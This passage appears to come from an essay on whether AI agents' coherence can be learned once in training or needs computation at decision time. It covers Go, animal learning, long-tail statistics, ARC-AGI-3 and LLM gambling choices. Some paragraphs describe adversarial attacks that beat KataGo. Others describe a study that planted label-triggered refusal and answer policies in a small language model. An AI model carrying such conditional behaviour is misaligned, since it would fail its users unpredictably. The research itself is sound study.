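An opponent with a new style of play can also create an unfamiliar situation. Go programs such as KataGo learn mainly by playing against themselves, so they rarely face strategies they wouldn't use. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version playing at superhuman strength. The attacker was weak enough that amateurs could beat it. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo failed to protect until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the same strategy.

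KataGo used search in these games, but this computation at decision time did not correct the network's misjudgment. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trap. The programs had learned to handle particular versions of the trap without learning a general rule for judging such positions.

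### A changed goal

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test how animals respond to a changed goal. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unappealing, usually by feeding them to the rat away from the lever and then giving it a drug that causes nausea. When the rat gets access to the lever again, pressing it no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn from tasting the pellets that pressing is no longer worthwhile. A rat that connects the lever with the pellets, and the pellets with nausea, should press less from the start.

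In a 1982 experiment by Christopher Adams, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets, which were then made unappealing to some of them. Of these rats, those that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets were still appealing. Longer training had apparently turned pressing into a habit that no longer depended on wanting the pellets. Attempts to produce the same effect in people by training them longer have often failed.

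An agent that learns by temporal-difference updates behaves like the rats with more training. Suppose it can go left for cheese worth 10 or right for water worth 4. With a discount of 0.9, its stored values at the start are 9 for left and 3.6 for right. If the cheese then becomes worthless, an agent that plans ahead recalculates the value of left as 0 and goes right immediately. An agent that relies on stored values still sees 9 against 3.6 and goes left. With a step size of 0.5, its value for left falls as follows:

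| | Value of left at the start | Value of reaching the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Before run 1 | 9 | 10 |
| After run 1 | 9 | 5 |
| After run 2 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| After run 3 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| After run 4 | 2.81 | 0.63 |

After the cheese is devalued, the agent still goes left for it four times. Before the first of these runs, its stored values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly for the old rewards, but not for the new ones. Its choices are consistent with each other, so a test that looks only for contradictions among them would not detect the problem.

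Training can prepare a policy for new goals if the goal is one of its inputs. In the flight task, each user has a different goal, and the trained models adapt to it within five rounds without changing their weights. But this preparation covers only the kinds of goals that appeared in training. For each feature, every simulated user wanted more, wanted less, or didn't care, so none of the 624 sets of preferences would fit a user who prefers flights of medium length.

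### Why training performance cannot settle the question

Training scores a policy only on the situations that occur in training. Two policies that make the same choices in those situations get the same score, even if only one of them stays coherent in new ones.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze what happens when a model behaves like a mixture of several fixed policies and picks one of them for each answer. Let wᵢ be the probability of picking policy i, rᵢ its average reward in training, and R the average reward of the whole mixture. If the weights come from a softmax of adjustable numbers ηᵢ, training changes those numbers at the rate

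dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

Policies that earn less than the highest reward eventually disappear. Among policies that share the highest reward, whichever starts with more weight grows faster. Suppose a policy that is coherent everywhere starts with 30% of the weight, one that is coherent only in training starts with 40%, and a useless one starts with 30%. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the useless one earns 0. By the time the useless policy has shrunk to 1% and the average training reward has reached 0.99, the policy that is coherent only in training has grown to 71%, and the one that is coherent everywhere has fallen to 28%.

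Barzdukas and colleagues built such a mixture in Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They labeled the same multiple-choice questions either A or B, and taught the model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labeled A correctly and refuses those labeled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. At first the model imitated each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, it almost always imitated Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions, but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labeled B. Training on the B questions had the opposite effect.

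Another experiment used tasks labeled with years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027. After further training on 2026 tasks, it still underperformed on 2027 tasks. Retraining this model each time the world changes would therefore always leave it unprepared for the next change.

The researchers planted these failures deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces them. The models in the flight and sampling experiments could also have learned rules that worked only on their training tasks, but they mostly didn't. Researchers learned this by testing the models on hotels, shopping and new distributions, and could not have learned it from training scores alone.

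## Rare situations and new combinations of choices

Even if the task, the world and the goal stay the same, a policy will keep encountering situations that weren't in its training, because most situations are rare. A distribution has a long tail when many cases are each unlikely but together make up a large share of the total. A doctor might see any one rare disease once in a career, but there are thousands of rare diseases, so patients with one of them are not unusual.

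### How often the next case is new

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, measures how much of the tail a set of examples has missed. The chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly the share of cases so far whose kind has appeared only once.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service program on a log of 1,000 requests. Sixty common kinds of request account for 700 of them, 90 kinds occur twice each, and 120 kinds occur once each. The estimated share of future requests that will be of a kind not in the log is 120/1,000, or about 12%. If one request is removed from the log at random, the chance that none of the other 999 is of the same kind is exactly 12%. The chance is almost the same for the next request, which is compared with 1,000 requests instead of 999. If requests are independent, there is a 92% chance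 that at least one of the next 20 will be of a new kind.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) bounds the estimate's error. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 16 percentage points for 1,000 cases and half a point for a million. The bound assumes that cases are independent, which is often false of real data. *Forking* (2026) used a version of the estimate to predict how often a short sequence of tokens would continue in a way not found in a large training text. The predictions were about 6% to 14% below the measured rates. One likely reason is that rare words come in clusters. A surname that appears five times in one article and nowhere else doesn't count as a word seen once, although it is just as unlikely as such a word to appear in the next article.

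The estimate also depends on how similar two requests must be to count as the same kind. Nearly every request is new if the wording has to match exactly, but almost none are if sharing a topic, such as refunds, is enough.

A combination of options can be new even when each option in it is familiar. With a thousand options, a billion training examples that each show one group could cover each of the 499,500 pairs about 2,000 times, or each of the 166,167,000 groups of three about six times. But there are about 41 billion groups of four, so a billion examples could cover at most 2.4% of them, and at most about 0.01% of the groups of five.

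The problem is easier than these numbers imply when the options don't interact. A shopper who values every item separately needs only 1,000 values and can add them up for any basket. But a left shoe is worth little without the right one. A policy has to learn such interactions too, and in the worst case every combination has its own interaction.

### Why average loss neglects the tail

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which weights each kind of question by how often it comes up. Suppose a network has ten units of capacity to divide between common questions (99% of the total) and rare ones (1%). The error rate on each kind starts at 100%, and every unit assigned to that kind halves it. An equal split leaves an error rate of 3.1% on both. Assigning eight units to the common questions and two to the rare ones gives the lowest average error rate, 0.6%, with error rates of 0.4% on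 common questions and 25% on rare ones. With only six units in total, the average is lowest when all six go to the common questions.

Real networks don't divide their capacity this neatly, and the common and rare questions may draw on the same knowledge. When they compete for capacity, though, minimizing the average error favors the common ones. Engineers can add more rare cases to the training data, but then the network does worse on the common ones.

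Neglecting rare questions is a particular problem for coherence because they are often logically related to common ones. A forecaster may judge the chance of rain very well and still give "rain with hail" a higher probability than rain.

*A Theory of Learning to Infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2020) uses limited capacity to explain why people pay too little attention to base rates, which serve as prior probabilities, in some experiments and too little attention to the evidence in others. Dasgupta and colleagues propose that the brain contains something like an amortized inference network, which experience has tuned to be accurate on average over the questions a person usually meets. The network learns to rely on whichever has usually been the better guide, base rates or evidence, and gives too little weight to the other.

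A simplified version shows how this works. Bayes's rule is a sum when probabilities are expressed as the logarithms of odds:

log posterior odds = a + b

Here a is the log odds from the base rate and b is the contribution of the evidence. Suppose a limited network can only output wa + (1 − w)b, so that it has to divide its attention between the two. If a and b vary independently around zero, with variances A and B, its average squared error is

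(1 − w)²A + w²B

which is lowest when w = A/(A + B). The network gives more weight to whichever input varies more in its training questions. If base rates have four times the variance, w is 0.8.

If the base rate favors a claim by 3 to 1 and the evidence counts against it by 3 to 1, the correct probability is 50%. This network answers 66%, and a network with the opposite training answers 34%. The error also causes incoherence. When two pieces of information arrive one after the other, the first determines the base rate for the second, so the same network can reach 66% or 34% from the same two facts, depending on their order.

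Dasgupta and colleagues tested the theory by changing the mix of questions. One group of volunteers practiced on questions where the base rates were more informative than the evidence, and another on questions where the evidence was more informative. Afterwards, each group relied more on whichever had been more informative in practice. This is good support for the theory, since a fixed bias in human reasoning would not reverse when the practice questions changed.

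### Whether novelty defeats paying once

All this suggests an argument that no agent can pay for its coherence once and be done:

1. Many of the situations and combinations that an agent meets in use did not occur in its training.
2. Training makes a policy's choices fit together only in the situations and combinations it includes.
3. Conflicts in the remaining cases build up, and the agent doesn't correct them.

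If all three premises are true, the agent has to keep computing, because its training covers only some of the situations it will meet. Premise 1 is hard to deny for any open-ended job, although how much training leaves uncovered depends on how finely we divide situations into kinds. The other two are more doubtful, because a network that has learned a rule doesn't need to see every case, and an agent may be able to notice and correct its mistakes.

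The reply to premise 2 works better for some questions than for others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. A model can learn arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, only from observations, while systematic facts, such as the sum of two large numbers, follow from rules. Rarity is a real barrier to learning arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala showed that a well-calibrated language model should produce falsehoods at a rate at least about equal to the fraction of such facts that appear only once in its training text.

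Coherence is on the systematic side, since the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 holds for every event. But applying such rules can require arbitrary facts. "George Eliot was a man" contradicts "Mary Ann Evans was a woman" only because George Eliot was her pen name, and a model that hasn't learned this can't detect the conflict.

### Learning rules that cover new combinations

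Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A child who has seen a red cube, a blue cube and a red sphere will recognize a blue sphere. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were unlikely to generalize this way because they work so differently from human thought. According to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), later tests gave mixed results, and some suggested that networks memorize long stretches of text instead of learning to recombine their parts.

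*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examined the question with images. Accuracy fell by between 27% and 95% on combinations that the networks had not seen in training. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. The networks did better on new combinations when the training set included more values of a concept, such as more kinds of object, even without more images.

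The same paper proves that very few combinations are enough if the network represents them in the right way, roughly as the sum of one part for each concept. The blue sphere then follows from the other three objects:

blue sphere = blue cube + red sphere − red cube

The proof requires only two combinations for each value of a concept. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, 200 well-chosen combinations out of 10,000 would be enough.

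This refutes premise 2 as a general rule, but the condition is demanding. A sum can't represent the value of the pair of shoes, which depends on having both. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), the number of examples an ordinary network needs tends to grow with the number of dimensions along which a task can vary, while a network of separate modules can manage with a constant number, at least on controlled benchmarks, but only if its modules match the structure of the task. So a network can cover combinations it has never seen when it has found the structure that generates them, but more data of the same sort won't necessarily help it find that structure.

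### A hundred linked choices

A simple calculation makes premise 3 look alarming. Suppose an agent makes the right choice 99% of the time, and a plan needs 100 right choices in a row. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Like the tolerances that accumulate in a chain of inferences, a small failure rate adds up to a large one.

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the same average reliability is compatible with almost any completion rate. The agent never completes the plan if exactly one choice goes wrong in every run, but it completes the plan 99% of the time if all the failures fall in the same 1% of runs, perhaps because it misunderstood the instructions. The 37% figure is probably too pessimistic for models whose errors cluster, as the best models' errors did in the test by Kelly and colleagues.

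Dependence between mistakes can also do harm, because one mistake may lead to an unfamiliar situation where another is more likely. This makes runs that contain a mistake worse, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a perfect run.

Coherence also differs from correctness here. Choices that all share an error can still be coherent, whereas independent errors tend to make them inconsistent with each other. A carpenter whose ruler is 1% too long will cut every board to the wrong length, but the boards will fit together. A carpenter with an accurate ruler and an unsteady hand may make smaller errors and still end up with a table that wobbles.

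Correcting mistakes changes the calculation more than any of this. If the agent catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective failure rate is 0.1% per choice, and its chance of completing the plan rises to 90%. How realistic this is depends on whether the agent can notice its mistakes. A robot can see that it has dropped a cup, but an agent can detect incoherent probabilities only by comparing its answers. Correction therefore helps to refute premise 3, but it usually takes computation at decision time, so it doesn't show that training alone is enough.

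### A test made of new games

Researchers can measure how well AI systems cope with novelty by giving them tasks that nobody has seen before. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of 135 small video games for this purpose. Each game shows a grid of colored cells, and the player must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so the games also test new combinations. Only 25 of the games are public, and the designers deliberately made the private ones different.

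The designers considered two games too similar if they could find a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also kept only games that at least two of ten human testers could complete on their first encounter.

At the launch in March 2026, the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%. The scoring makes these results look slightly worse than they were. To score a level, the human number of moves is divided by the system's number and the result is squared, with a small bonus for using fewer moves than the human. A system that completes every level but needs ten times as many moves as a person scores only 1%.

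AI systems improved quickly after that and can now handle novelty of this kind. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup.

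It is less clear how much of this success comes from amortization. If a game is really new, its rules can't be in the weights, and the model has to work them out while playing. ARC Prize describes how GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward from one move to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

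| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning clearly improves the score on the standard setup, but medium effort is already enough on the adapted one. A plausible explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct its understanding of the game repeatedly, and may not do so the same way each time. The chess network that kept switching between winning plans had a similar weakness.

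Memory also made a large difference in other results. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) retained GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensed its history. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent framework that lets the same model store notes and write programs that simulate the game. The model scored 13.3% on the public games by itself and 85.1% with the framework. Scores on public games need some caution, because engineers can fit a framework to those games. The ARC Prize Foundation found that one framework raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

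Frieder (2026) used a much smaller open model in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. The model records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files as it plays. The best version scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

Much of the models' success still comes from training. Between March and September, the best score on the standard setup rose from 0.50% to 62.7%, and most of this probably came from better models. Models can't learn the rules of an unknown game in training, but they can learn a method for discovering them, much as the coin-flipping networks learned a method for estimating the bias of a new coin. The models learn this method once, during training, but using it takes more work in each game.

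A less impressive kind of amortization is to train a model on so many similar tasks that the test tasks are hardly new and the model barely needs to adapt. The ARC Prize Foundation warns that developers can do this by generating millions of tasks, and it believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of its test. As evidence, it notes that a Gemini 3 model correctly translated numbers into the test's colors, although the prompt contained neither the translation nor the test's name. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 make this kind of training harder but can't rule it out. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by that model's use of explicit rules but considers the robustness of this ability an open question.

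*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) separates the two contributions more cleanly by testing one network with and without learning during play. The network has 35 million weights and is trained on recordings of other games before it predicts the next picture in a game. Copying the previous picture gets 98.8% of the cells right, so average accuracy is a poor measure. The researchers instead tracked 69 individual rules, such as one that rotates any piece on a certain tile, and measured accuracy only on the cells each rule changed.

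With its weights fixed, the network learned few of the rules. When it updated its weights after every move, its average accuracy reached 70% within 36 occurrences for half of the rules, and within 100 for 62% of them. A lookup table of earlier moves did much worse. The updated network also predicted moves it had not seen, so it had learned something more general than a list of cases. On the next level, where the same rules apply to a new layout, its accuracy fell slightly for key presses and much more for clicks.

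A larger network might have learned more before play began, so the result doesn't show that a network with fixed weights must fail. A large language model with fixed weights did better than the other baselines and kept improving as it saw more of the game. The study left out rules that occurred fewer than three times in a typical recording, since there would be no later occurrences to test. An agent can't learn the rarest rules from repetition, whether or not it can update its weights.

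## When to compute again at the moment of decision

Amortization is a matter of degree. An agent can start from a trained network's quick answer and then improve it with as much or as little further computation as it likes.

### Refining a quick answer

An ordinary encoder gets only one pass at each question. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, trained a network to improve its answer in several steps instead. Let λ be the numbers that describe the current answer, such as the mean and variance of each hidden quantity. At each step, a program calculates the slope of the ELBO, which shows how the score would change if each number rose slightly. The network then turns the slope and the current answer into a new answer:

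λ ← f_φ(slope of the ELBO at λ, λ)

In the army puzzle, if q is the current guess for the probability that the captain defected, the slope is log(0.245/0.045) − log[q/(1 − q)]. At a guess of 0.7, the slope is about 0.85, so the guess should rise. At the correct answer of 0.845, the slope is zero. The slope comes from the prior and likelihood for the case at hand, so it points in the right direction even in a case unlike anything in training, though the network still has to choose a sensible step.

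On handwritten digits, the network reached better answers than conventional optimizers, and in fewer steps. It was trained with only 16 steps per image but remained stable over hundreds. Marino and colleagues show that an ordinary encoder is essentially the special case with one step. The iterative network had only a slightly lower loss on digits than such an encoder, 83.84 nats instead of 84.14. On news articles, it reduced perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among) from 323 to 285. It needs more computation than the encoder for each image or article.

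A simpler mixture, which *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes, uses the encoder's answer as the starting point for ordinary optimization.

Refinement can also supply information that a single pass lacks. *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) extends the method to sequences, where the agent makes a prediction and then corrects it. In the umbrella example, the agent would use a week of storms to make its prediction for today, then adjust it after seeing an umbrella.

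### Search guided by a trained network

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines a trained network with search in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the position's value. Before each move, the program runs hundreds of simulations from the current position. At every turn in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest score:

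score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of this move in earlier simulations, and P is the network's probability for it. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that took this move, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it tried most often.

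Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. It has tried move A 90 times, with a network probability of 0.80 and an average value of 0.50. It has tried move B 9 times, with a network probability of 0.10 and an average value of 0.55. A scores 0.50 + 0.80 × 10/91, or about 0.59, and B scores 0.55 + 0.10 × 10/10 = 0.65. The program tries B in the next simulation, even though the network gave A eight times the probability.

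Even a little search can resolve a conflict between a network's choice of move and its value estimates. In the puzzles where Leela's network dropped the correct move, its value estimates almost always favored that move, so comparing the positions after the two moves would have been enough to reverse the choice. But search can also repeat the network's mistakes. The program may never try a good move if the network gives it a probability of 0.001, and the network also evaluates the positions that the search reaches. This helps explain why search didn't save KataGo from the ring trap.

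### Turning deliberation into quick answers

AlphaZero also learns from its own searches. If a search tries move A in 30% of its simulations and move B in 60%, training shifts the network's probabilities toward those shares and its value estimate toward the result of the game. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which become new training data. Anthony, Tian and Barber developed a similar method for the board game Hex in 2017 and called it expert iteration, with the search as a slow expert and the network as its apprentice.

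Like a Bellman update, this training makes the estimate for one position consistent with the estimates for later positions, but the search looks many moves ahead. The training positions also come from the program's own play, which reduces the mismatch between training and play that arises when a network copies a stronger player. Still, the trained network is weaker alone than with search. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

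Engineers can also train a language model to give immediately the answers it would otherwise reach through written reasoning. Researchers at Meta tried this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). It worked for several techniques, such as having the model rephrase a question before answering, but not for step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, as one would expect if some problems take more steps than a single pass allows. Training can also replace part of the computation. After Kim and colleagues trained Llama to agree with its own later answers, one sample answer in the prompt was as effective as five.

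Distillation preserves the mistakes in an agent's deliberation as well as the successes. It also helps most with questions similar to those the agent has already deliberated about, so the agent still needs to compute at decision time when it faces a new kind of question.

### Whether more reasoning makes choices more coherent

Written reasoning makes language models better at choosing between gambles. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), models that reason step by step choose almost rationally, but without such reasoning their choices are noisy and sometimes ignore the probabilities.

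*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with a program that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. The study used three pairs of gambles and varied the order, the wording and whether the model saw probabilities or a list of past payoffs. Among the leading models, the reasoning models' choices correlated with the program's at 0.86 to 1, while the conversational models' choices correlated at below 0.5.

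Maximizing average payoff is a stricter standard than coherence, since a cautious agent can coherently prefer a smaller, safer sum. The effect of option order is more relevant to coherence. Order hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. If a model picks whichever gamble comes first, no ranking of the gambles can explain its choices.

The comparison doesn't show that computation at decision time causes the difference. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and concluded that the key factor is training in mathematical reasoning, which also changes the weights. Writing more doesn't always help either, since models usually came closer to maximizing payoff with a one-sentence explanation than with a mathematical one.

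*Sparks of Rationality* gives more direct evidence because some of the models it tests can answer with or without written reasoning. Across model families and sizes, models that reasoned followed the four axioms of expected utility more closely. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from a sure sum to a gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average. Without reasoning, models' choices often barely depended on how the gamble's average value compared with the sure sum.

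Yet Qwen3-4B remained easy to exploit even with reasoning. It would pay an average of $7.89 for an everyday item such as a mug or umbrella but sell it for $5.17. A trader could repeatedly sell it an item and buy the item back, keeping $2.72 each time. All the tested models set their selling prices below their buying prices. People instead tend to ask too much for what they own, which loses them some good trades but doesn't expose them to this money pump. *Sparks of Rationality* suggests that the models learned in training to be helpful and so name prices that seem fair to the buyer.

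Reasoning can also build on a bad premise. When prompted to act mildly afraid, the model reasoned that a frightened person would avoid risk, and it never gambled, however good the odds.

The clearest contrary result concerns two ways of asking about the same gambles. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each of 28 pairs contained a likely small prize and an unlikely large one. In separate sessions, a model chose between the two gambles and set a selling price for each. If p is the share of choices that favor the safer gamble and q is the probability that the model prices it higher, the rate of disagreement is

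p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

For example, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.35, choice and price disagree 59% of the time. Random variation in the answers could explain some of this disagreement, but at least |p − q|, or 45 percentage points, must have another cause.

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum that random variation can't explain | 34.2% | 27.1% |
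| Remainder | 14.2% | 3.6% |

More reasoning removed only about a fifth of the systematic disagreement, but about three quarters of the rest. The models gave steadier answers to each question, but their answers to different questions still conflicted. These conflicts were rare when one gamble was plainly better, so the models could evidently compare gambles.

A likely reason is that the extra reasoning took place separately for each question. A model that reasons for longer about a price still has no record of which gamble it chose in another session. Andrews notes that *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* similarly found substantial violations in forecasts, even from models that used extended reasoning. By contrast, asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 stock questions together nearly eliminated its incoherence. Considering related questions together therefore seems to matter at least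 as much as reasoning for longer.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to consider related events when they answer a single question. The reward could penalize the arbitrage profit available from a whole group of answers. A model trained this way would compare the events itself, but its answers would be longer.

### Accepting the quick answer only if it passes a check

Another approach is to compute more only when the quick answer looks unreliable. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* does this in three stages. If a dataset passes checks such as the distance test, the scientist accepts the network's posterior. Otherwise, a program tries to correct the posterior by reweighting samples from it. If the correction looks unreliable too, the program runs MCMC, starting from the network's samples to save time.

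The weights are the same ratios that the self-consistency penalty compares. If the network gives the captain's defection a probability of 0.7, they are 0.35 for "defected" and 0.15 for "loyal". The reweighted probability of defection is then

(0.7 × 0.35) / (0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.15) = 0.245/0.29 ≈ 0.845

which is exactly right. With a finite number of samples it would be approximate. The usual warning sign is that a few samples carry most of the weight, because the result then depends on very little evidence.

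But suppose the network gives defection a probability of only 0.001. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples contain no defections. If that happens, every sample has the same weight, so this check finds nothing wrong, and the program reports that the captain is certainly loyal. The check is most likely to fail when the network is confidently wrong, so it needs to be used with other checks, such as the distance test, that don't rely on the network's own samples.

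Checking can save a lot of computation. Suppose a quick answer takes 1 unit of computation, full computation takes 100, and 5% of cases are hard. If every case gets a quick answer and a perfect detector sends only the hard ones on to full computation, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per case, not counting the detector's own computation. The table compares this with less reliable detectors. The comparison assumes that quick answers are always right in easy cases and wrong in hard ones, that full computation is always right, and that cases are independent.

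| Detector | Cases sent on | Average cost | Wrong answers | Chance that 100 answers are all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| Catches half the hard cases | 2.5% | 3.5 | 2.5% | 8% |
| Catches 90%, but also flags 20% of easy cases | 23.5% | 24.5 | 0.5% | 61% |
| Perfect | 5% | 6 | 0% | 100% |

The detector that misses half the hard cases uses 3.5 units of computation instead of 6, but a plan that needs 100 right answers in a row will then usually fail. A more cautious detector makes the plan much more likely to succeed, but it uses seven times as much computation, mostly because of false alarms.

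### Recognizing which cases are hard

The agent needs a detector to recognize unfamiliar cases, but the detector is usually learned too, so it may fail in the same situations as the policy it is supposed to protect.

This difficulty is serious, but checking can still help because recognizing a hard case can be much easier than solving it. A family doctor who can't diagnose a rare disease may still see that the symptoms don't fit a common one and refer the patient to a specialist. However, language models don't yet seem especially good at deciding where to spend effort. Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, found that reasoning models' use of computation varied widely and unpredictably across queries. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* reports that extended reasoning greatly improved models' inferences from evidence but only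 modestly improved their choices of what evidence to gather.

A detector that checks one case at a time will also miss incoherence between answers, even when every question is familiar. Arbitrage profit could be used to detect incoherence in a group of answers, but it wouldn't flag answers that are coherent and wrong. An agent would therefore also need a test for unfamiliar cases.

### What cheaper computation changes

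For a single decision, an agent should run the full computation if the expected harm from a wrong quick answer exceeds the cost of that computation. If a wrong answer does $1 of harm and the full computation costs 10 cents, the agent should run it whenever the quick answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the cost falls to 1 cent, the threshold falls to 1%, so the agent should run the full computation in more cases.

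People may use cheaper computation to give agents more decisions to make. If an agent goes from 100 linked decisions to 1,000, the number of pairs to compare rises about a hundredfold and the number of triples about a thousandfold. If the price of computation fell tenfold, the same budget would then cover only about a tenth of the comparisons needed to check the same share of pairs.

The outcome depends on how the decisions are linked. If they form a tree, 1,000 decisions have only 999 links, and a tenfold fall in price is almost exactly enough to pay for checking every link. An engineer may therefore save more computation by limiting how an agent's decisions depend on one another than by waiting for the price to fall.
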